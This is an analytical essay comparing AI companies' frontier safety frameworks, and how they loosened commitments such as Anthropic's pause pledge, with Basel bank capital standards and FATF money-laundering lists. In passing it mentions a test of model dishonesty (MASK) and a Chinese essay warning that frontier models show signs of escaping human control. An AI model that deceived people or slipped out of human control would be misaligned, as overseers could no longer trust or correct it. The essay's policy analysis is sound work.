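In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and drew the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers scored the frameworks,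 and two others reviewed the scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that copied the best passage on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most of the gap between 18% and 54% comes from companies not adopting what another company had already written. The gap between 54% and 100% reflects less badly on the companies, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises.

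To prove that a company has broken its framework, an outsider has to show that some condition was met and that the company then failed to do what it had promised. The wording of most frameworks makes both difficult to show. Companies describe the risk they will not accept with words such as "severe", and every one of them scored below 25% on defining it in terms an outsider could verify. The promised action is often optional. OpenAI leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a competitor's model was equally dangerous.

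Google DeepMind loosened a commitment when it revised its framework. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, after testing by people who try to make the model misbehave and after revising its account of the threats. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A critic could have called a skipped update a breach of version 2.0, but under version 3.0 Google could answer that it had not thought the update necessary.

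Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. There is a reasonable case for their vagueness, because in 2024 nobody knew exactly which tests or safeguards would matter for later models. But Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own planning than as promises others can enforce.

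They also found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Perhaps the leaders could learn from smaller companies. But a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous may also be able to promise a great deal while giving up little. A detailed framework from a company like G42 is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the same text would be from OpenAI.

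### How the promises changed

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one version of their framework. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version.

A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. If a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account pointed to the right area without giving the direction or substance, it was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent.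 Three examples:

- Announced: Meta's response to a model with "high" risk used to be "Do not release" and became "Deploy with mitigations". Its changelog states exactly that.
- Partly announced: Microsoft moved from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule.
- Silent: OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to test its models. In the next version only an optional clause on outside testing remained, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the difference.

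The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account fails to identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

If a company makes 50 material changes, announces 18, partly announces 17 and does not announce the other 15, the strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (15 + 17) / 50 = 64%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 15 / 50 = 30%. The difference of 34 percentage points is the share of changes that the company only partly announced.

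Zhu found the same rates across the real frameworks. In the eight pairs where the company had published an account of the revision, the accounts left out 252 of 392 material changes on the strict measure and 118 on the lenient one. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. The new texts were public, so readers could compare them line by line. But a journalist or customer who relied on the company's explanation would have missed most of the material changes on the strict measure, and about 30% on the lenient one.

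Across all twelve pairs, most changes to existing commitments also weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document (230 of 306, or 75%). The later versions added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these additions are counted, the 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes. It is probably fairest to say that companies loosened many old commitments while adding new ones. The count cannot show whether the additions made up for the losses.

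Companies were less open about changes that weakened a commitment. On the strict measure, they made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the two rates are nearly equal. Companies seem to mention the areas they loosen about as often as those they tighten, but to describe the loosening more vaguely.

Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then decided 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Zhu also re-examined 249 disputed cases after further runs by Claude models, but no second person coded anything independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. After the re-examination, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell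 only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, though it drops to 49% when counted by section instead of by single commitment.

The eight pairs also exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Redlined revisions have a silent rate of zero by definition, so the headline rate describes revisions that a company explained only in prose or in a list. The rate also covers only changes in wording. A company can weaken a sentence about testing and still test as carefully as before, or stop testing without changing the sentence.

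### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short safety report on 16 April. For about three weeks, people could use one of the world's most capable models but could not read how Google had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

Google had accepted the White House commitment to report publicly on its models, including its safety evaluations, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it handled severe risks. It called the March version experimental. Neither commitment included a rule on whether an experimental version counts as a release, or a deadline for reporting. Wang and colleagues criticized the White House text in general for setting no conditions for satisfactory conduct. Stelling and colleagues examined Google's own framework later that year and found no commitment to publish evaluation results.

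So Google went against the evident purpose of its promises, which was to let outsiders see the evidence when it mattered, but arguably kept to their wording. A yes-or-no score can miss late reporting. Wang and colleagues had given Google the point for reporting safety evaluations, which was correct as of the end of 2024, but a company would earn that point whether it published its report on the day of release or months later.

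### xAI's framework

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It planned to publish a finished version within three months but took six. In the meantime, in July, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

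The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of cyberattack skills, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI could say that the draft was not binding and that it had learned more about which tests were useful. But removing the thresholds after releasing a model that exceeded them looks bad, and it resembles the mock compliance of the Thai banks.

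The August version also weakened other commitments. xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but now wrote that it "may" give qualified outsiders fuller information. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but now wrote that it may do so. Zhu counted 27 material changes to existing commitments between the two versions, including 17 that weakened them and 10 that strengthened them. In June 2026 xAI removed one of its few remaining numerical limits, which required a model's answers to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It replaced the limit with a general description of how it judges risk.

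### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them since February 2026. Anthropic's promise to pause has changed several times.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it said it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this change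 as a silent weakening because Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention it.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still firmly promised to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed its stricter level of security and that security was not ready. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, Anthropic also said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, since it would then be adding little to the danger.

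Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It would never apply to a developer that is level with its competitors, which is when a pause would most damage the developer's competitive position.

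The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks nobody can contain makes no exception for close competition between developers. Anthropic could argue that it still sets its own thresholds, as the Seoul text allows, and that it does not create a danger that would exist anyway. But a reader of the Seoul announcement in 2024 would not have expected the pause to depend on what other companies were doing.

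Anthropic was open about this change and published a long explanation. It argued that its revised promises were difficult but achievable for a single company, and that the industry would have to deal with the larger risks together. It also added 26 commitments, and under the new policy it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision, of which 58 were silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. Those 27 include the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for smaller revisions, but not for this one.

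The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI, for example, may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

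One argument for these revisions is that if one careful company stops while four others carry on, the world may be no safer and the careful company loses its influence. But that was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made its original promise. The promise had since become harder to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, by the first half of 2026 models were crossing thresholds that the companies themselves considered too serious for an unrestricted release. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected companies to revise a promise under these conditions if breaking it carried no penalty.

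### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The OECD's questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima process covers seven areas, including how a company assesses risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. Of the nine large developers the Future of Life Institute follows, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed substantive reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three are based in China, which is not a G7 member.

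Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all reported to the OECD, also have the three highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, which covered a period before the OECD's questionnaire existed. Among leading developers, the OECD process therefore drew reports from those that already disclosed the most. It put their answers into a common format, which makes them easier to compare. It did not bring in xAI, which had released a model without publishing its test results, or Mistral, which had no framework to report on. Because companies describe their own practices, the reports show what they are willing to say about their safety work but cannot establish whether that work is any good.

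### Cause or coincidence

Several of the practices in these commitments predate them. In 2022, Anthropic described how it had people attack its models to find new kinds of harm, a year before it promised the White House to do such testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. For these three companies, the Seoul commitments mostly recorded what they were already doing. Governments may even have based the international text on the leading companies' existing practice.

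The companies that published frameworks later are better evidence of an effect. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three policies, and seven months later there were twelve. Many of the new ones appeared within days of the Paris deadline, including Amazon's on 9 February 2025 and xAI's draft on the 10th. Some companies may have been preparing for legal duties to publish frameworks, then under discussion in Europe, but that would not explain why they published in the same week as a summit. It is hard to believe that Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would all have written such a document by then if nobody had asked them to.

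The Seoul commitments also spread a common template. By December 2025, all twelve frameworks described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Most addressed the same dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Governments had taken an idea from a small non-profit and three developers and persuaded companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates to adopt it. A shared format lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one drops a promise. The studies by Stelling and Zhu would have had far less material if only three companies had published frameworks.

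Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the commitments changed how anyone builds AI. Publishing a document takes little effort. The six signatories that published nothing suffered no penalty under the commitments, and none has published since. Half of the published frameworks lack thresholds or a condition for halting development or deployment, which were the demanding part of the Seoul promise. As their models became more dangerous, leading developers loosened the promises that could have stopped a release. On this view, companies kept the disclosure commitments, which resemble the IMF's data standard, but rewrote the limits on their own conduct, which resemble a capital requirement.

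The sceptics have the stronger case on conduct, though partly because conduct is so hard to observe. There is some evidence of restraint. For example, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. Safety frameworks are meant to produce decisions like this, but a company that feared lawsuits or the anger of the US government would have had good reason to restrict such a model even if it had never signed a voluntary commitment.

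Researchers could get better evidence by applying Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators to what each company had published in the year before it signed, and checking whether the scores rose faster after signing than before. Companies joined on three different dates, so an effect of signing should appear in each group after its own date, whereas a general trend towards openness should raise all the groups' scores at once. A comparison with similar companies that never signed would also help, although almost every large Western developer has signed something. The most convincing case would be a scheduled release that a company held back because a test crossed a threshold in its framework, but showing that the release would otherwise have gone ahead would require internal records that only the company has.

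## Why powerful states adopted the bank capital standards

Leading AI developers loosened their most burdensome promises. In 1988, by contrast, the central banks of the richest countries accepted a standard that would cost many of their banks a good deal, even though no outside power could force them to. The usual explanation is that banks compete across borders, so each country was more willing to impose the cost if its rivals' banks had to bear it too.

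### What a capital requirement costs

A bank's capital ratio compares its capital with its risk-weighted assets:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

With risk weighting, a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. Under Basel I, a loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country at zero. Suppose a bank has lent 60 to companies, 80 to homebuyers and 50 to its own government. It has lent 190 in total, but its risk-weighted assets are 60 + 40 + 0 = 100. The minimum ratio is 8%, so the bank needs capital of 8 and can borrow the other 182 from depositors and other creditors.

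Shareholders supply most of the capital, and they expect a higher return than depositors because they bear the first losses. A bank that needs 4 in capital instead of 8 for the same loans can therefore charge its customers less, or keep the 8 and lend twice as much. This is why bankers care so much about what foreign regulators require of their competitors.

Basel II let large banks estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own models. If the bank's model cuts its risk-weighted assets from 100 to 60, it needs capital of only 4.8, although it has made exactly the same loans. The Basel Committee limited this saving in 2017 with an output floor, under which the modelled figure can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard weights:

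risk-weighted assets = the larger of 60 and 0.725 × 100, which is 72.5

required capital = 0.08 × 72.5 = 5.8

The floor removes 1.0 of the 3.2 that the bank had saved by using its model. It doesn't constrain a bank whose model produces 72.5 or more, so it mainly affects the banks with the most favourable models, which lobbied hard against it. Regulators require extra capital on top of the 8%, but the arithmetic is the same.

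### How competition with Japan produced Basel I

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt. The largest American banks had lent developing countries more than their total capital, so a series of defaults could have ruined them. Congress approved more money for the IMF to deal with the crisis, but in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 it also told American regulators to strengthen bank capital and to press other governments to do the same. American banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held much less capital and were expanding quickly abroad.

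If American regulators left the capital rules unchanged, the next debt crisis might bring down a large bank. But if they tightened the rules without other countries doing the same, loans would move to less cautious foreign banks, and American banks would complain to Congress.

In January 1987, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for measuring capital. They implicitly threatened to apply the same test to foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London. Japanese banks needed access to both cities. Japan reached an agreement with the two central banks within the year, and the Basel Committee adopted the accord in July 1988, with a deadline of the end of 1992 for meeting it.

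Japan also won a concession. Its banks owned large blocks of shares in other companies, and the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains on those shares as lower-quality capital. While the Tokyo stock market was booming, this made the 8% capital minimum much easier to reach.

It is doubtful that the accord levelled the field between banks from different countries. The economist John Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained as news of the agreement came out, which suggests that investors did not expect it to end the Japanese advantage. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, questioned whether all the participants benefited. They argued that American politicians used the accord to shift onto foreign banks part of the cost of satisfying voters angry about the debt crisis.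 On either account, US regulators had a strong reason to want a common rule, because it let them tighten their own with less harm to American banks' competitiveness.

### Simmons's two variables

The political scientist Beth Simmons (2001) generalized this kind of history in *The International Politics of Harmonization*. In her account, the authorities of the dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States and to a lesser extent Britain, act as the leading regulator. They change a rule for their own reasons, and regulators elsewhere decide whether to copy the change.

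What happens next depends on how much other countries gain by copying the rule and how much harm the leader suffers if they don't. The harm could be lost business, or instability that spreads from a badly supervised foreign bank. Combining the two gives four predictions:

| | Leader suffers little if others do not copy | Leader suffers a lot if others do not copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Others have a strong reason to copy** | The rule spreads through market pressure, and international bodies have little to do | The rule spreads through market pressure, and international bodies help with common definitions and technical advice |
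| **Others have a weak reason to copy** | Rules stay different, and regulators cooperate case by case if at all | The leader applies political pressure, often through an international body that also monitors the others |

Accounting rules belong in the top left cell, because a company that wants to sell shares in New York has good reason to adopt American rules, and the United States loses little if the company stays away. Simmons put bank capital in the top right, because lenders came to see a Basel ratio as a sign of a sound bank, and regulators who ignored the standard put their own banks at a disadvantage. She put money laundering in the bottom right, because a country that attracts dirty money may profit from lax rules while other countries bear the harm.

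Bank capital's place in the table explains why well over a hundred countries eventually adopted Basel I, though most had no seat on the Committee, but it fits 1987 less well. Japan had little reason to copy a rule that would slow its banks' growth, and it joined only after the two leading financial centres had threatened its access to their markets. In its first year, the accord seems to belong in the bottom right cell. It moved up the table as lenders and rating agencies began to use the ratio, which they could do only because regulators had already agreed on one. A standard can therefore help create the incentive to copy it.

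### Basel II and the reluctant leader

Basel II is harder to explain with theories in which the leading regulator spreads its own rules. The Federal Reserve was the main force behind it, but the United States then failed to apply it on time.

*The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance* (Quaglia, 2019) traces the negotiations over the new rules, which began in 1999. Large international banks took part from early on, partly because the Basel Committee needed their expertise on risk models. Congress did not hold a hearing until February 2003. American regulators then decided to apply the rules to only about a dozen banks, which held roughly two thirds of the country's bank assets, and to leave some 7,000 others on Basel I.

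In 2005 the regulators estimated that this would reduce required capital at the banks covered by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which pays depositors when a bank fails, worried about stability. Small local banks worried that their largest competitors would get a cost advantage. The small banks found plenty of sympathy in Congress, because almost every member of the House of Representatives has small banks in their district, while the largest banks are concentrated in a few states.

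The regulators delayed their proposal and added limits on how far capital could fall. Citigroup, JPMorgan and two other large banks protested that this version would "give foreign banks a competitive advantage over US banks". The regulators issued the final rules in December 2007, after the Basel deadline, and the financial crisis arrived before the rules had any practical effect.

The European Union, by contrast, passed its law in June 2006 and applied it to all banks. Smaller European banks could use a simple version of the modelling approach, and the European Commission expected capital requirements to fall by about 5% on average, so few banks had reason to object.

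Simmons's two variables help explain part of this. A standard that lowers capital at big banks gives the leader little reason to worry about countries that keep the old, stricter rule, since those countries' banks will be at a disadvantage. The pressure that produced Basel I was therefore missing. But the variables don't explain why the United States itself held back, because they leave out who gained and lost inside the country. Quaglia argues that regulators and big banks shape a standard abroad, where few others are watching, and that smaller banks and legislators have their say when their country decides how to implement it.

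### Stricter than the minimum, and slower than the deadline

After 2008 the United States went well beyond the agreed minimum, which a government that cared only about competition would not do, because stricter rules put its own banks at a disadvantage. The final American version of Basel III, issued in 2013, set an extra limit on borrowing by the eight largest banks, despite their objections. Small banks won easier treatment after regulators received a petition with more than 14,000 signatures and a letter from over fifty senators. Quaglia notes that the small banks' association welcomed the stricter rule for the largest banks.

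The EU departed from Basel III. European banks lent heavily to small businesses and relied on types of funding that Basel III no longer counted as capital. The banks had failed to get the terms they wanted in Basel, but the European Parliament was more receptive, and EU law gave loans to small businesses a lower risk weight than the accord allowed. The United States was late with Basel II and mostly followed Basel III, while the EU did the reverse. Both are financial great powers that helped write the two accords, so influence over the text evidently did not guarantee compliance with it.

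Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, looked for a similar pattern in all the Committee's member states, using data on when each one put the separate parts of Basel III into effect between 2011 and 2019. Mitchell found that countries where companies get most of their money from banks adopted the parts that favoured banks sooner, and the other parts later, than countries where companies raise much of their money by selling shares and bonds. Mitchell's explanation is that a government whose economy runs on bank loans has reason to protect its banks even if they do not lobby for it.

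Delay is attractive under soft law because a government can miss a deadline without rejecting the standard. It can remain committed to it while giving its banks a few more years under the old rules. Studies that record only whether a country adopted a standard, and not when, will not detect these delays.

### The American retreat on Basel III

The last part of Basel III, which American bankers call the endgame, includes the output floor and new rules for measuring credit, trading and operational risk. The Basel Committee agreed on most of it in 2017 and set 1 January 2023 as the starting date, but the United States had not published a proposal to implement it by then.

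It published one later in 2023, and the regulators estimated that it would raise capital requirements by 16% at affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A softer version planned in 2024 lowered the figure to 9% for the largest banks. Part of the increase came from going beyond Basel. The law firm Debevoise (2026) notes that the 2023 proposal gave home and consumer loans higher risk weights than the international text did. The proposal also included minimum safety margins for some short-term lending against securities, which no other major jurisdiction had introduced. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and some regulators opposed it too.

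On 19 March 2026 the regulators withdrew it and proposed three new rules. Federal Reserve staff estimated how these and separate changes to the Fed's stress tests would alter requirements for common equity, the highest-quality capital. The figures come from Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026):

| | Nine largest or most international banks | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets | Smaller banks |
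|---|---|---|---|
| New Basel III rules | +1.4% | | |
| Lower surcharge on the biggest banks | −3.8% | | |
| Revised standard risk weights | | −6.1% | −7.8% |
| Counting unrealised gains and losses on securities | | +3.1% | |
| Stress test changes | −2.4% | −2.2% | |
| **Total** | **−4.8%** | **−5.2%** | **−7.8%** |

Together, the changes would reduce the common equity required of the nine largest banks by about $42 billion, or 4.8%, from $860 billion. The Basel rules themselves would raise requirements slightly. The reduction comes from the surcharge and the stress tests, where American rules had gone beyond the international minimum, so it does not by itself mean that the United States is breaking with Basel.

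Parts of the proposal do depart from the accord. The regulators wrote that they would adopt Basel treatments only where these improved the measurement of risk, fitted American law and suited American banks. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the departures modest. Michael Barr, who held that post when the Fed issued the 2023 proposal, cast the Fed's only vote against the new package and counted "over 20 material downward deviations" from the standard. Some departures are stricter than the accord. For instance, the regulators declined to adopt Basel's lower risk weights for some small-business loans and certain infrastructure projects.

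The public could comment until 18 June. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed should finish the rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed has scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026).

Freshfields reports that authorities in the EU and Britain postponed full implementation because of the American delay. Like American regulators in 1983, they worried that their banks would bear a cost that foreign competitors escaped. The competition that had helped to create the common standard now gave other countries a reason to wait for the United States, the largest member.

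The Basel Committee's figures for 30 September 2026 fit this explanation. Three quarters of its member jurisdictions had published all the final rules, but only 47% had completed implementation, more than three and a half years after the agreed date. The output floor and the new credit risk rules were in force in around 85% of jurisdictions, compared with just over 40% for the new trading risk rules. The big American, European and British banks compete most directly in trading, so it is plausible that regulators delayed the trading rules to see what the United States would do. The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027, and all but a few members have announced a date no later than April.

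Members have been slow, but most have put an expensive rule into binding law without a treaty requiring it. They seem to have joined the agreement because they wanted a level playing field, while domestic politics determined how fast and how fully each one carried it out.

### Do AI developers want a level playing field?

Many people in AI companies now argue, much as American bankers did in 1983, that a limit is acceptable if competitors face it too. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed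 the call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would subject all leading American developers to outside testing, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Statements like these are weak evidence of what a company would accept. A chief executive can safely support a slowdown that depends on everyone else, since it may never happen. But Anthropic has also acted without waiting for OpenAI or Google to do the same. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

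The six-week delay resembles the American decision to exceed the Basel minimum in that both show a competitor sometimes accepts a handicap voluntarily. But the handicap here is small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying for six weeks is also easier than promising in advance to stop for as long as a danger lasts, which is the commitment Anthropic gave up in February.

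If a common limit slowed all AI developers by the same amount, those in front would stay in front. Companies further back may suspect that the leaders want to protect their position, much as Oatley and Nabors suspected that the United States used Basel I to shift costs onto foreign banks. The leaders can want both safety and an advantage. More capital did make banks safer, and American regulators also wanted Japanese banks to pay for some of it.

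### Why companies cannot simply copy the Basel bargain

Central banks could agree on a common capital ratio in 1988 because they were public authorities. If commercial banks had agreed among themselves to restrict their lending, they would have formed a cartel. AI companies that agree among themselves to train more slowly similarly risk breaking US antitrust law, which forbids most agreements between competitors to limit what they supply.

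Chatbot subscribers tested this on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim may well fail, because courts usually require evidence that competitors made an agreement, not just that they said or did similar things. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation long before a judge rules on it, particularly detailed cooperation in which companies would have to tell one another when they plan to train a model and how large it will be.

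Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can probably share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour without much legal risk, but a joint schedule for training or release is far riskier. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

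A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, since obeying a law is not conspiracy. It would also do for developers what the Basel accord did for American banks, at least inside the United States, though it would not bind developers in China.

### Which of Simmons's conditions hold

Simmons's condition that the leader would suffer if others did not copy its strict standard clearly holds for AI, and the leader would probably suffer more than in banking. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese developers could catch up. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that models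 with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind.

These are rough measures, and American companies have stronger models they haven't released. Still, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new generation could use up most of a three-month lead. A dangerous model trained in either China or the United States could also directly harm people in the other country.

The incentive to copy a standard depends on what it requires. A developer benefits from good tests and secure computers even if no other developer has them, because they help protect its model from theft and its own systems from damage by the model. Standards for testing and security could therefore spread without much pressure. Official opinion in China may be moving in this direction. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping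 human control. Developers have less reason to copy a standard that requires them to slow down. A developer that is behind gains most if the others slow down and it does not, and lenders and customers do not currently offer worse terms to a developer that trained its latest model too quickly.

Simmons also assumes a leading regulator with a rule that others can copy. The United States has the leading companies, but Congress has passed no law setting safety limits for frontier models. In 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could show Japan a worked-out method and say they meant to apply it at home. American negotiators have nothing comparable to offer China, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why Chinese companies should accept limits that American companies have not.

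For limits on speed, then, AI belongs in the bottom right cell, where the leader suffers if others don't adopt the standard, others have little reason to adopt it, and it spreads only under pressure. The United States can apply pressure through advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

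The threat to Japanese banks in 1987 differed from US chip controls because a bank could keep its business in London and New York by raising enough capital. The US government has made no comparable public offer to let Chinese developers buy chips if they adopt a safety standard and allow others to verify it. Without such an offer, the chip controls may slow Chinese companies down but give them no reason to adopt American standards.

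## Market discipline and the anti-money-laundering lists

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could put pressure on Japanese banks in 1987 because they controlled access to the New York and London markets. The FATF controls no market and cannot fine anyone. Its best-known tool is a pair of public lists of countries whose anti-money-laundering controls fall short. How much a listing hurts a country depends on how banks elsewhere respond.

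This kind of pressure is market discipline: lenders, customers, insurers or investors treat those who ignore a standard worse than those who follow it. It suits a standard-setter without legal powers, because somebody else does the punishing. But it changes conduct only if four premises hold:

- The signal is public and credible. Outsiders can see who falls short, and they trust the judgement.
- Counterparties act on it. Banks and investors charge more, check more or stay away.
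- The target depends on them. A country that hardly uses foreign banks loses little when they leave.
- Real reform is the cheapest way off the list. If a new law on paper is enough, a government can pass the law and stop there.

Without that last premise, the penalty may be severe and still produce nothing better than mock compliance.

### From evaluation to listing

Each country in the FATF's network goes through a mutual evaluation about once a decade. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the steps. The FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country at least six months before the evaluators arrive. The team usually consists of five experts volunteered by other members, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. The visit takes about ten business days. The plenary, the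 meeting of all FATF members, discusses the report at least 27 weeks after the visit. It hears from both the evaluators and the country, and decides the final text.

A country that does badly normally gets a year to fix the worst problems. If it doesn't, the plenary can put it on one of two lists, which the FATF updates every February, June and October. The FATF (2026) defines the grey list as countries that have promised to fix their "strategic deficiencies" within an agreed time and accept closer monitoring. Countries that have made too little progress or won't cooperate go on the black list.

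The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 grey-listed jurisdictions in June. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The article mentions no additions, so 18 should remain.

| | Who is on it | What the FATF wants from banks |
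|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Eighteen jurisdictions, among them Angola, Kenya and Vietnam | To take the listing into account when they assess risk |
| Black list, with enhanced due diligence | Myanmar | Extra checks on customers and payments |
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran and North Korea | To restrict or end business with the country |

The grey list, which covers most of the listed countries, requires almost nothing of banks, and the FATF explicitly does not call for extra checks on those countries. National regulators are slightly more insistent. In June the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to weigh the list in their risk assessments, and in October the US Treasury's financial crime agency told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their procedures. A bank's compliance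 officer, who takes the blame for a scandal but gets no credit for profitable business, may well treat that as a reason to check more.

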